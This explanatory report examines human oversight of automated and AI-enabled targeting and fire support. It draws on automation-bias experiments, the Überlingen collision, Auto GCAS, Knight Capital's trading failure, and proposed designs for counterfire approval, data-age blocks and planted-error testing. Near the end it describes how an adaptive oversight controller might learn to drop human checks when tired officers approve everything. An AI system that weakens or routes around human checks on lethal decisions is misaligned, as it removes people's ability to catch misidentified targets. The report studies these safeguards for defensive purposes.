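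*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon and prevents an attack. A reviewer who received only a map symbol marked "armed" would have nothing to check it against. The old record behind the Minab strike was likewise internally consistent.

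A similar situation arose in the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, where one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not confirm whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their measure of automation bias for that reason. This was sound, but it means the cadets' low error rate applies only where the reviewer can check the answer.

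An experiment on simulated drone strikes shows how people may behave when they can't check automated advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol. Participants tried to remember which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

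When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance, after the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16%, although the robot's agreement gave no information about whether they were right.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not reproduce military target identification. It tested memory of a brief image, and participants never learned whether the robot had been right. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less confident initially, and deferring was reasonable if they believed it was competent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that advice sways people who can't check it than that people ignore evidence in front of them.

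### How far the results carry over to combat

Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias. Almost all participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, so real reviewers have more reason to be careful. The cadets volunteered for a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, in return for 0.1% of their course points, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Among studies of software that explains its output, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

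Other differences suggest the opposite. The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was wrong about half the time, so participants had far more errors to notice than users of good targeting software would. The participants were also not nine hours into a shift or under pressure from a commander to find more targets. The pilots who shut down an engine were experts doing a familiar task, although in a simulator.

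People may still defer to an adviser after working with it for months. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets spend three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. The dilemma had no correct answer, and the study had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers asked again. But the similar results for robots and humans suggest that some of what looks like automation bias is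 ordinary deference to an adviser.

Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that training, procedures and policies can build automation bias into an organisation, much as Hawley concluded about Patriot crews. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues warn that if senior leaders write procedures instructing soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those leaders are at fault. They apply this to Israel's Lavender system, arguing that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, testing individual analysts for automation bias would miss the most important decision, which was the commanders' decision to accept that level of confidence.

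The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even capable people, and that the effect varies with skill, workload and the chance to check the advice. They don't provide an error rate that a commander could apply to a real targeting cell. Measuring one would require working crews using their actual software at their usual pace. For a sample of nominations, reviewers would record their own judgment before seeing the software's. A separate team with fresh images and other intelligence would then determine whether each approved or rejected target was valid, since checking only strikes would miss valid targets that reviewers had rejected.

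Measuring a catch rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 96 wrong nominations. To find that many if 2% of nominations are wrong, researchers would need to check about 4,800, almost five times the number of targets that American forces hit on the first day of the Iran war. Planting known errors would reduce that number, but seeing errors more often might make reviewers more alert than they are in ordinary work.

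## Automatic action in aviation and finance

Airlines, air forces and stockbrokers also use systems that work too fast for a supervisor to check each action. The people involved are professionals doing their real jobs, and investigators often have second-by-second records of what they and the machines did.

### How TCAS separates two aircraft

Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners apart. If they fail, the pilots' last resort is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without ground equipment. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from how long its reply takes, and reads its altitude from the reply. Every second, it recalculates how soon the two aircraft will be closest.

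According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gives a "traffic" alert at cruising height 48 seconds before two aircraft would be closest. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

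TCAS therefore chooses the manoeuvre, but the pilot still has to fly it. The standard allows pilots five seconds to react. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, calculate that a level aircraft then needs about three more seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 35 seconds' notice, each aircraft changes height by about:

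12.5 × 3 + 25 × 27 ≈ 710 feet

Two aircraft that start at the same height will pass about 1,400 feet apart if both crews comply. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, the aircraft stay level with each other.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Times below are in Universal Time, two hours behind local time.

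| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives a traffic alert | TCAS gives a traffic alert |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a quick descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS commands a descent, which the pilot begins about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
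| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet to the same height, the Tupolev following the controller's order and the Boeing following TCAS. The controller's order would have kept them apart if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS would have done so if the Tupolev had climbed.

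A copilot with no assigned role on the Tupolev twice pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The first time, the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order seemed to confirm the first, but the controller did not know about the advisories, because TCAS did not transmit them to the ground. The controller's first order began only seven seconds before the TCAS advisory, and the BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the order had not come first.

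The controller had noticed the danger late. The controller was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

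### Which instruction prevails

In 2002 a crew could find support for following either the TCAS advisory or the controller. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to controllers. In a letter to governments, the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO (2002), quoted training guidance from 1997 that advised pilots to follow the advisory if the two conflicted. However, ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgment.

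The danger was known before the two aircraft collided, and Law, of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, was already preparing a bulletin about it. In *ACAS Bulletin 1*, Law (2002) described an earlier case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of an advisory, and urged all crews to follow TCAS.

That October the BFU recommended that advisories should prevail. Japan asked for the same change after a near-collision between two of its airliners in 2001, and ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if a controller orders otherwise, and must never manoeuvre against it. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* prohibits the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

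The pilot can still refuse a TCAS advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings also take precedence over TCAS in the revised ICAO wording. But a pilot may not refuse simply because the controller disagrees. FlightGlobal explains that the controller's radar is less accurate than TCAS and updates more slowly. The other crew may also be following the opposite advisory.

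Pilots often fail to follow advisories correctly, even though the rule is clear. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 advisories in a year of radar data from Europe's busiest airspace. After eight seconds, pilots were following 38% correctly, had not followed almost 24%, and were going the wrong way in 33%, FlightGlobal reports. The eight-second test is strict, because even a pilot who reacts on time needs slightly longer to get a level aircraft to the required vertical rate. But pilots also frequently failed to follow longer "climb" and "descend" advisories correctly.

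Pilots' own reports suggest much better compliance. The *TCAS RA Survey* estimated that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories, most often because they had seen the other aircraft. Some pilots may believe they complied when they reacted too weakly or too late. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and controllers responded to the radar study by calling for regular refresher training.

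Poorly worded advisories have caused some errors. "Adjust vertical speed" told pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but one Airbus pilot responded by climbing much faster, according to Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*. The newer version of TCAS has a "level off" advisory, which is harder to misunderstand. Airbus's A380 and A350 can fly the advisory automatically. 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus added this feature partly because it worried that pilots would react slowly or incorrectly.

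### The automatic pull-up on the F-16 and F-35

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. To prevent them, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

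Suppose a jet is diving at 250 metres a second at an angle of 30 degrees, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. After subtracting gravity, a 5 g pull turns its path upward with an acceleration of about 40 metres per second squared. The height it loses while pulling out is:

250² ÷ 40 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

If rolling the wings level takes one second, the aircraft descends another 125 metres in that time. The system must therefore act at about 335 metres, when the ground is less than three seconds away. A pilot who needed three seconds to approve the manoeuvre would approve it too late.

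Waiting until the last moment also helps avoid unwanted activations. A pilot who flies low on purpose will normally pull up before the system has to intervene. If the system acted five seconds earlier, it would interrupt many deliberate manoeuvres, and pilots might switch it off.

A conscious pilot can override Auto GCAS. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system on the F-35A first prompts the pilot to act, takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond, and then gives it back. An unconscious pilot can't approve anything, so a system that waited for consent would fail when the pilot needs it most. When a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, Auto GCAS began the recovery, and the pilot woke up and helped to complete it.

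Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which also worked on the system, gives 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated and probably several years old, so the total may now be higher. The evidence for a save is very strong when the pilot was unconscious, but weaker when a distracted pilot might still have noticed the ground. Neither count includes unwanted activations, which would help show the system's drawbacks.

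### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without anyone approving each one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the router failed on 1 August 2012.

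In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once a customer had received all the shares requested. But in 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted those shares and did not test Power Peg again.

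When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders that customers no longer needed. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the router but did not know they needed to. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails about a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and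 it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, though they did not need to find it before disconnecting the router. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

A rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have pre-trade limits. These automatically block an order before it reaches the market if it appears to be an error or a duplicate, or if it would take the firm past a preset amount of capital. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but exceeding it did not block any orders. On average, the unwanted positions grew by:

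($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $148 million a minute

At that rate, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds, long before anyone understood the fault. A trader who disagrees with such a block must get the limit raised before the order can go out. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the rule.

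American regulators also require market-wide halts. Trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. At 20%, trading ends for the day. These halts give people time to think during a general panic, but they would probably not have stopped Knight. Its purchases and sales were nearly equal in value and spread over 154 stocks, so they were unlikely to push the whole index down.

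### How far the comparison applies to fire support

The consequences of a mistaken action are very different in fire support:

| Automatic action | If it is a mistake | If it is needed but does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS commands a climb or descent | The aircraft leaves its assigned height unnecessarily | Two aircraft may collide |
| Auto GCAS pulls up | It interrupts the pilot's manoeuvre | The aircraft hits the ground |
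| A pre-trade limit blocks an order | The firm loses a legitimate trade | The firm may lose hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A battery fires at a reported howitzer | It may kill civilians or friendly soldiers | The howitzer may keep firing at friendly troops |

TCAS and Auto GCAS move the user's own aircraft away from danger. An unnecessary manoeuvre can injure someone or create a new conflict, but it is usually much less serious than a collision, so it is reasonable to act on a prediction without waiting for proof. An artillery system that acted on a prediction in this way could kill people it had misidentified.

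The hazard is also easier to define in aviation. TCAS has to predict where another aircraft is going, but not identify who is on board. Auto GCAS requires the aircraft's path and the shape of the ground. A system that fires at a howitzer must establish that the target is an enemy gun and is still there. Somebody must also judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, which more precise measurements of distance and speed do not settle.

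Nobody normally tries to deceive the two aviation systems either. The other aircraft's transponder is designed to help the system detect it, and terrain is fixed, whereas an enemy can use jamming and decoys. Finance is somewhere in between, because other traders can profit from a firm's mistakes. But regulators can halt trading for everyone at once, while a commander who pauses to check a target can't make the enemy pause too.

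Knight's router is a closer parallel to an automatic weapon, because its own actions caused the harm and its speed multiplied a single mistake. The pre-trade limit that should have stopped it resembles the engagement limits on a weapon. The three cases support automatic blocks on dangerous shots much more strongly than automatic firing. For example, software can stop a shell from crossing a helicopter's path without judging whether the target is lawful. But a false block could leave a platoon without help, so someone must be able to check and override it quickly.

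Missile defence is the military task most like collision avoidance, because the crew may have only seconds and a successful interception prevents harm. But the Patriot shootdowns show that a system can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Auto GCAS does not have to tell aircraft from missiles, so its success is weak evidence that automatic missile defence is safe for friendly aircraft.

Fire support can apply one lesson from Überlingen directly by deciding before an emergency which of two conflicting instructions crews should follow. The rule need not be the same as in aviation. A pilot who ignores TCAS may fly into an aircraft that is following the opposite advisory, but a gun crew that obeys a late order to hold fire creates no such danger. Holding fire may still lead to deaths if the target is a real threat.

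## Designing oversight that fits the time available

A supervisor who has ten seconds during an engagement may have had a week beforehand to set limits, and will have time afterwards to find out what went wrong. When to check a fact depends on how quickly it can change. Staff can look up a hospital's location days ahead, but someone has to look just before the strike to see whether a bus has stopped beside the target.

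### Before the engagement

Engagement limits may be the only control over a weapon that operators cannot communicate with after launch. They address failures such as the V2U drones' reported departure from their planned mission. They also mean losing some targets, since a drone confined to one square kilometre will not attack a truck parked just outside it. No published trial compares weapons with and without such limits. Knight Capital's losses show that a limit is of little use if the system can keep acting after exceeding it.

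Wood and Rebera argue that the less commanders understand about how an opaque system fails, the more tightly they should limit where and when it operates. They treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander can handle the current threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. The commander might then give the machine a narrow task, such as intercepting missiles and drones, and keep the other decisions. Planning this early makes sense because an exhausted commander will set limits badly.

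Forces also need rules for which missions may pass automatically. *Target Acquisition and IEW Systems*, part of an older American manual, describes four kinds of zone that staff can enter in a weapon-locating radar's computer:

| Zone | Where staff put it | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical friendly zone | Around troops or places the force can't afford to lose | Requests fire at once on any weapon firing into the zone, unless the radar operator overrides it |
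| Call-for-fire zone | Over suspected enemy firing positions | Requests fire on any weapon it locates there, normally at a lower priority |
| Artillery target intelligence zone | Over enemy areas the commander wants to watch | Reports the weapon but doesn't request fire |
| Censor zone | Over areas to ignore, such as a friendly battery's position | Reports nothing, even to the operator |

For a critical friendly zone, the radar operator is on the loop, though the staff who receive the request for fire can still refuse it. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-09.12* (2015) also describes a "quickfire channel", through which the radar can send a target straight to a battery's computer. Because this bypasses the staff who normally clear the target, the manual requires controls to ensure that clearance still happens.

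Zones save time but need constant upkeep. If a friendly battery moves and its censor zone doesn't, the radar may report the battery as an enemy and ignore an enemy gun at the old position. The manuals describe how to use the zones but not how often they cause mistakes.

It also matters which people an automatic route leaves out. *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes a missile whose path crossed an air corridor. An operator at the corps saw an amber warning and accepted the mission, and the software then sent it to the Army's staff at the air headquarters to approve or refuse. In the planned "optimum" version, the corps operator would no longer have to act. Cutting this step was sensible because that operator mostly passed the question on, while the staff at the air headquarters could find out about aircraft in the corridor.

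Data-age limits address the failure at Minab, where commanders bypassed warnings about old records. A clearer warning would probably not have helped, since one of CNN's sources, quoted by Aydogan, said of the data, "It was obviously old info". A block on old records would have kept the school off the target list until somebody compared its record with recent evidence.

Such blocks could create a lot of work. The Decoder reports that some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If a limit blocks 300 of 1,000 targets and each takes half an hour to verify, the work takes 150 person-hours, or ten hours for 15 analysts. The limit should therefore depend on the target, since a howitzer's position may be out of date in minutes, while data on a bridge will probably still be accurate next year.

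A block on targets with outdated records should measure a record's age from when someone last confirmed what the site is used for. People had reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its record, so a block that reset whenever someone opened the file would have failed too. Commanders will sometimes need to override a block, but the person who approves the override should not also be responsible for filling the target list.

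Oversight also requires enough staff to do the checking. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites ProPublica's finding that about 200 people worked on preventing and assessing civilian harm before the Pentagon's cuts. More staff would not have been enough at Minab, where, according to the Los Angeles Times, there had also been a decision not to involve Centcom's team in planning and operations.

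Finally, crews need tests at the pace of combat. In the Lieber Institute analysis, Ezekannagha recommends regular exercises that combine communications problems with decisions about lawful targets and civilian harm. She also wants operators to learn the signs of flawed or incomplete data. A test could raise the number of missions per hour until the crew started missing errors, rather than follow a fixed drill like those of the Patriot crews. If a crew catches eight of ten errors at 20 missions an hour but only three of ten at 40, its commander knows that the crew needs more people or fewer missions before the rate reaches 40.

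### During the engagement

An officer needs as long to veto a shot sensibly as to approve one:

time available ≥ time to understand the situation + time to check + time to reply

If the officer has enough time to decide, approval and veto differ only in what happens when nobody answers. The choice between them should therefore depend on whether wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire would be worse. If nobody answers, the system should not strike a building that poses no immediate threat, but it may have to fire at a missile about to hit a ship. If the officer doesn't have enough time, neither method gives them real control, and the force must rely on limits it set earlier or hold fire.

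Requiring approval means that some targets will leave during the check. The best evidence for requiring approval anyway comes from April 2003, when Patriot officers spared a second Navy jet.

Checks should also use a source that the earlier steps did not, which the checks at Kandahar and Kunduz lacked. For counterfire, the U.S. Army suggests using drones to confirm or deny what the radar found. Its manual also describes microphones that detect mortar and rocket launches. They are too imprecise for aiming but might still confirm that something fired from roughly where the radar indicated. A drone sent to the radar's coordinates is only partly independent, because it can show what is there but the coordinates may be wrong. The drone also has to be nearby already, which takes it away from other work.

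Supervisors need to know when a sensor or link has degraded. Gettysburg's log recorded repeated identification faults that the new watch didn't know about. Some gaps are routine. The Army manual advises radar crews not to transmit for more than two minutes at a stretch if the enemy can detect them, so enemy guns may be firing even when the screen shows nothing. But people ignore frequent alerts, as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails. It would be safer for a fault to limit what the system may do. If friendly positions stop updating, for example, missions near those units could be barred from the automatic route until someone confirms the positions by radio. This will delay some safe missions whenever the network is poor.

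Anyone who sees a serious error should be able to stop the firing, whatever their rank. On Gettysburg, a shout stopped the firing after radio calls had failed. The order to stop should therefore have its own channel and take effect before anyone debates it. At Kunduz, the gunship kept firing for 19 minutes after the hospital's staff first called, so an order that took effect immediately could have ended the attack much sooner.

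A mistaken stop order may leave soldiers without fire support, and an enemy may try to send a false one. The channel therefore needs a way to verify the sender, and the commander must be able to lift the order quickly. Individual cases provide good evidence for this measure, but controlled tests do not.

### After the engagement

Logs help investigators tell whether an error came from a bad record, a hasty approval or a software fault. According to an article in War on the Rocks, reviewers of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how software chose a target, the force loses that chance to learn. Crifasi, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a study that rejected two AI targeting methods because they could not justify their results.

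Even if a model can't generate an explanation of its output, its log can record the input data, the software version, what the officer saw and when they answered. Such logs take up storage and need protection from the enemy. They should also be copied off the weapon or vehicle regularly, or the evidence may be lost with it.

Damage assessment can reveal an error that everyone missed. Ezekannagha notes that the law of war imposes no general duty to assess every attack. A force short of drones could assess every strike near civilians and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, the force would learn little about the strikes it considered safe.

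Investigations are slower, and leaders can withhold the results. The Straits Times reports that the House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its Minab report within 30 days of completion. But that deadline would never start if the investigation never formally ended. Other crews shouldn't have to wait for a full report either. A short technical warning could go out within days, before the question of blame is settled. The Patriot units in Kuwait needed such a warning about false missile tracks.

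The last measure is to withdraw authority from a system or its users, as the Air Force did with Patriot units in 2003 at the risk of slower missile defence. Wood and Rebera would also keep opaque systems away from commanders who can't judge their own limits, and have tired users wait until they recover. Agreeing on the trigger in advance would help. For example, a system might lose its automatic route after two confirmed misidentifications in 100 checks, until somebody finds the cause.

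### Varying the machine's authority

Fixed rules can be too strict in open desert and too loose in a town. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, writing at the U.S. Army War College, propose varying the amount of human checking for each target, because software may find thousands of possible targets faster than analysts can inspect them.

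Their controller uses two main inputs, the AI's confidence in its identification and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. It then chooses one of three levels of oversight:

- At maximum oversight, a person verifies the result of every step.
- At moderate oversight, a person inspects a result if the AI's confidence or the assessed risk of harm fails a strict threshold.
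- At minimum oversight, the software handles every step except the final decision to fire.

A person makes that final decision at all three levels.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the proposal's example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four combinations therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose the designer assigns these oversight values, where 0 is minimum and 1 is maximum:

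| AI confidence | Commander's risk tolerance | Oversight value |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 1 |
| High | Low | 0.5 |

The result is:

0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5

Results between 0.25 and 0.75 lead to moderate oversight. The result changes gradually with confidence, but the choice among the three oversight levels still has cut-offs.

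The proposal could direct scarce analysts to the cases that need them most, but it is untested, and Lowrance and colleagues leave the experiments to future work. Its main weakness is the confidence score, which comes from the classifier itself and may stay high even when the classifier is wrong. They acknowledge that a classifier trained on summer images is likely to make such mistakes in winter.

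Measuring actual errors would be better but takes time. Suppose staff check a random 20 of 500 nominations at the end of each day, and snow raises the error rate from 2% to 20%. The sample will contain about four errors instead of the usual zero or one, so the staff will probably notice. By then the system will have produced about 100 wrong nominations. Hourly checks would shorten the delay but take more work.

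A safer version would reduce the machine's authority as soon as the weather, region or software changed, and restore it only after new checks. This would slow the force just when the battle was changing. Letting the commander adjust the risk tolerance has the opposite problem, because a commander under pressure may raise it when careful checking is most needed.

Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a later version could learn how much oversight to require by tracking whether people had corrected its past decisions. If tired officers approved everything, it might learn that their checks were unnecessary.

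### Measuring the oversight itself

Crifasi lists time as the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting. But if an army measures only time, every human check will look like a delay, so it also needs to know which errors the checks catch.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. Testers might change a building's use in a copy of the database or move a friendly unit onto a target. The software must stop the planted errors from reaching a weapon, and it is safer to run these tests in exercises than in live operations. Small tests measure the catch rate only roughly. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

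Planted errors test whether people notice a bad nomination, but they don't reveal real targets that the software missed. To find those, Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to search some of the images without cues from the software.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If two reviewers each reject 20 of 1,000 nominations, one may have found 15 real errors and the other only one. Someone must therefore check a sample of both rejections and approvals. A sudden fall in the override rate is still worth investigating, because the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

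Averages can also hide hurried reviews. If 90% of reviews take ten seconds and the rest take 18.5 minutes, the average is two minutes. The log should show the whole range of review times and whether the reviewer opened the underlying evidence. A minimum review time would be less useful, because people could leave the page open while doing something else.

The review-load formula gives the total staff needed, but urgent missions don't arrive evenly. Suppose 20 an hour arrive at random and each takes an average of two minutes to review. One officer would be busy for only 40 minutes of the hour, yet under a standard queueing model, missions would wait an average of four minutes before review. Most counterfire can't wait that long. A second officer would cut the average wait to about 15 seconds, because the spare capacity keeps the queue short even though both officers would seem underused. Lowrance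 and colleagues suggest that a busy cell could instead pass missions to another cell, which would need to know the area well enough to judge them.

### A counterfire cell with two minutes to decide

Suppose an enemy howitzer usually leaves three minutes after it fires, and a loaded rocket launcher is in position 50 kilometres away, as in Ezekannagha's example for the Lieber Institute. The rocket's flight takes one minute, so the fire support cell has two minutes for everything else. The other times in this design are invented, and nobody has tested the design as a whole.

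The cell does as much as possible before the howitzer fires. Staff update the no-strike list, agree with the airspace controllers on a corridor for the rocket, and ask the battalions where their patrols will be. The commander sets the permitted area, the weapon and the level of expected civilian harm above which the cell may not fire without permission. A drone watches the most likely firing positions.

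| Seconds after the radar report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | Software runs all the checks in parallel and computes the firing data |
| 15 | Software blocks the mission or sends it to an officer with any doubts marked |
| 15–100 | The officer examines the mission and approves or refuses it |
| 50 | A second officer receives an alert if the first has not opened the mission |
| 100 | The mission expires if nobody has approved it |
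| 100–120 | The launcher receives the order and fires, unless someone stops it |
| 180 | The rocket lands, and the drone looks at the result |

The software compares the position with the permitted area, the no-strike list, friendly units and aircraft. It also looks for a second source that supports the radar report. A no-strike object inside the safety buffer blocks the mission. If there may be a friendly unit or there is no second source, the software flags the doubt to the officer. If data are missing or too old, the software must treat the check as failed.

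For friendly patrols, the software can calculate how far they may have moved:

possible distance = last reported distance − speed × age of the report

Suppose a four-minute-old report puts a patrol 900 metres from the target. If the patrol walks at 1.5 metres a second, it could now be as close as 540 metres, which is still outside a 300-metre buffer. If the report is eight minutes old, the patrol could be 180 metres away, so the officer must call the patrol's battalion. If the battalion hasn't answered by second 100, the cell doesn't fire.

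Every mission needs an officer's approval, even if it passes all the automatic checks. In a clear case, the officer might check the drone's video, the map and the expected civilian harm, and approve the mission, all within 20 seconds. A doubtful case can take up to 85 seconds.

If the officer doesn't answer before the mission expires, the system doesn't fire, because the howitzer may already be leaving or the officer may have seen something alarming and not yet responded. A late approval can't restart an expired mission. The staff can keep the position as intelligence and send the drone to look for the howitzer's next hiding place, then start a new mission with new data.

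This design can fail if several guns fire at once. Four simultaneous doubtful cases that each take a minute to review need four officers, because one officer can finish only one review in the 85 seconds available. The software can combine guns firing from the same place, but an enemy could spread its guns out to overload the cell. The commander should see how many missions expired and why. If many of the expired missions were sound, the cell needs more officers or better preparation.

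### An opponent with fewer checks

One objection is that an enemy who skips these checks will fire first. In this example, the cell could launch after 35 seconds without an officer's approval, compared with 55 seconds for a clear case or 120 for the slowest doubtful one. At four rounds a minute, an enemy gun could fire one or two more rounds during a 20-second approval and about six more during an 85-second one.

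The design reduces this delay by running the automatic checks in parallel and doing much of the work beforehand. The human check adds 20 seconds to a clear mission rather than several minutes. Removing it would save little time for a howitzer platoon that still has to get into position.

The article in War on the Rocks accepts that Western forces must match their opponents' capabilities, but argues that they should redesign oversight rather than abandon it. By its calculation, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is a useful warning about pace, but it applies only if decisions are made one after another on the day of the strikes. Several reviewers can work at once, and they can check fixed targets weeks earlier.

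The article also proposes using AI as a "live red team" that keeps testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could find problems without waiting for a person to read every file. But if the red team uses the same outdated database, it may approve the same school as a target. The article also notes that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

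Some questions can be considered before the engagement. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully attack a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Both can discuss a known headquarters in advance, including whether an attack might end ceasefire talks, but they can't know whether a family will be standing outside when the missile arrives.

An army could measure the trade-off between speed and checking in counterfire by running an exercise in which two cells get the same missions but only one needs an officer's approval to fire. It could then compare how many enemy guns each cell hit in time and how many friendly or civilian positions each attacked by mistake.
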